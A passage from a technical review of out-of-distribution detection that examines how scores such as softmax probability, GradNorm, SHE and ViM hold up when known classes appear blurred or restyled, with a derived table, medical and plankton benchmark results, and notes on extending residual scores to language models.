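### Blurred and restyled images of known classes

In the standard test, the in-distribution images come from the same source as the training images. A camera in use will also produce blurred, dark or oddly framed pictures of known classes, and a detector should accept those. The full-spectrum test of Zhang and colleagues adds such images to the in-distribution side and leaves the OOD sets unchanged. For ImageNet-1K, it adds 10,000 images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur (ImageNet-C), 30,000 drawings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and 10,000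 newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2).

Most scores lose more than ten points of near-shift AUROC. The true damage is worse than that, because the 45,000 ordinary test images are still part of the average. AUROC averages over in-distribution images, so

$$A_{\text{full}} = \tfrac{45}{95}\,A_{\text{standard}} + \tfrac{50}{95}\,A_{\text{shifted}},$$

and one can solve for the AUROC against the 50,000 shifted images alone. The table does this for three scores on the ResNet-50. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient at the output layer. SHE measures how well the feature matches the average training feature of the predicted class, so it is the nearest thing to a distance score among the three.

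| Score | Near: standard | Near: full | Near: shifted only | Far: standard | Far: full | Far: shifted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | **76.0** | 60.8 | 47.1 | 85.2 | 72.3 | 60.7 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | **62.7** | **53.5** | 90.3 | **83.5** | **77.4** |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 49.9 | **90.9** | 83.0 | 75.9 |

On near shift, all three scores are close to guessing when the known classes look unfamiliar. The softmax probability is below 50%, meaning that slightly more often than not it rates a random drawing or blurred photograph of a known class as more unfamiliar than a random image of an unknown class. It also falls from first of the three to last, which is a reason for caution about its good near-shift record in the standard test.

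The tabulated results don't include the residual, ViM, KNN or the Mahalanobis score, and there are arguments both ways about how a residual would do. Corruption may weaken the network's response and shorten the feature, in which case the residual would shrink and the image would be accepted. But a sculpture or a cartoon could activate directions that photographs rarely use, which would enlarge the residual. The Textures count suggests false alarms, at least on convolutional networks, since ViM on BiT rejected 96 of 112 images, most of which contained a known object. Running the residual on ImageNet-R alone would test this and take little compute.

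How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged image. Zhang and colleagues argue that rejecting a blurred dog wastes the classifier's ability to recognise it, but the classifier often fails to recognise shifted images. The ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on the full set, which implies about 35% on the shifted images. The detector is therefore penalised for rejecting many images that the classifier would have got wrong, and in a safety-critical system the user probably wants those images rejected.

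Changing the training helps more than changing the score. With AugMix training, near-shift AUROC in the full-spectrum test rises to 63.1% for the softmax probability and 69.7% for SHE. MOS, which trains the classifier with groups of related classes, drops the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Its implied AUROC against the shifted images alone is about 60%.

### Medical images, plankton and text

Evidence from other kinds of images is mixed. Gutbrod and colleagues built OpenMIBOOD from 14 medical data sets in three fields and tested 24 scores on it. Like the full-spectrum test, the benchmark includes images of known classes from changed conditions. They mainly conclude that results from natural photographs do not carry over to medical images, so success on ImageNet is a poor reason to use ASH or ReAct on medical images.

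Results on plankton images were more favourable to subspace methods. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han et al., 2025) compared 22 scores and found that ViM did best, especially on far shift. This agrees with the pattern on convolutional ImageNet classifiers. But ViM combines the residual with the energy score, so its win is weak evidence for the residual itself.

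No text benchmark seems to compare a subspace residual on its own with Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances, either on text classifiers or on language-model activations. OpenOOD v1.5 covers image classification, and Zhang and colleagues leave language tasks to a later version.

The image results give little basis for guessing how the scores would rank on language models, because the setting is different. A residual is easy to apply to a language model. Many language models have no bias in the output layer, so all logits are zero at the zero vector. The residual of Wang and colleagues then has its origin at the zero vector and differs from the PCA error only in not subtracting the training mean. The Mahalanobis score is harder to apply because it needs classes, and ordinary text has no obvious ones. A text classifier with a fixed set of labels has them, so it would be the easiest place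 to start. The test should include both unknown topics in a familiar style and known topics in an unfamiliar style. Otherwise it will mix up new content and new appearance, as Textures does for images.
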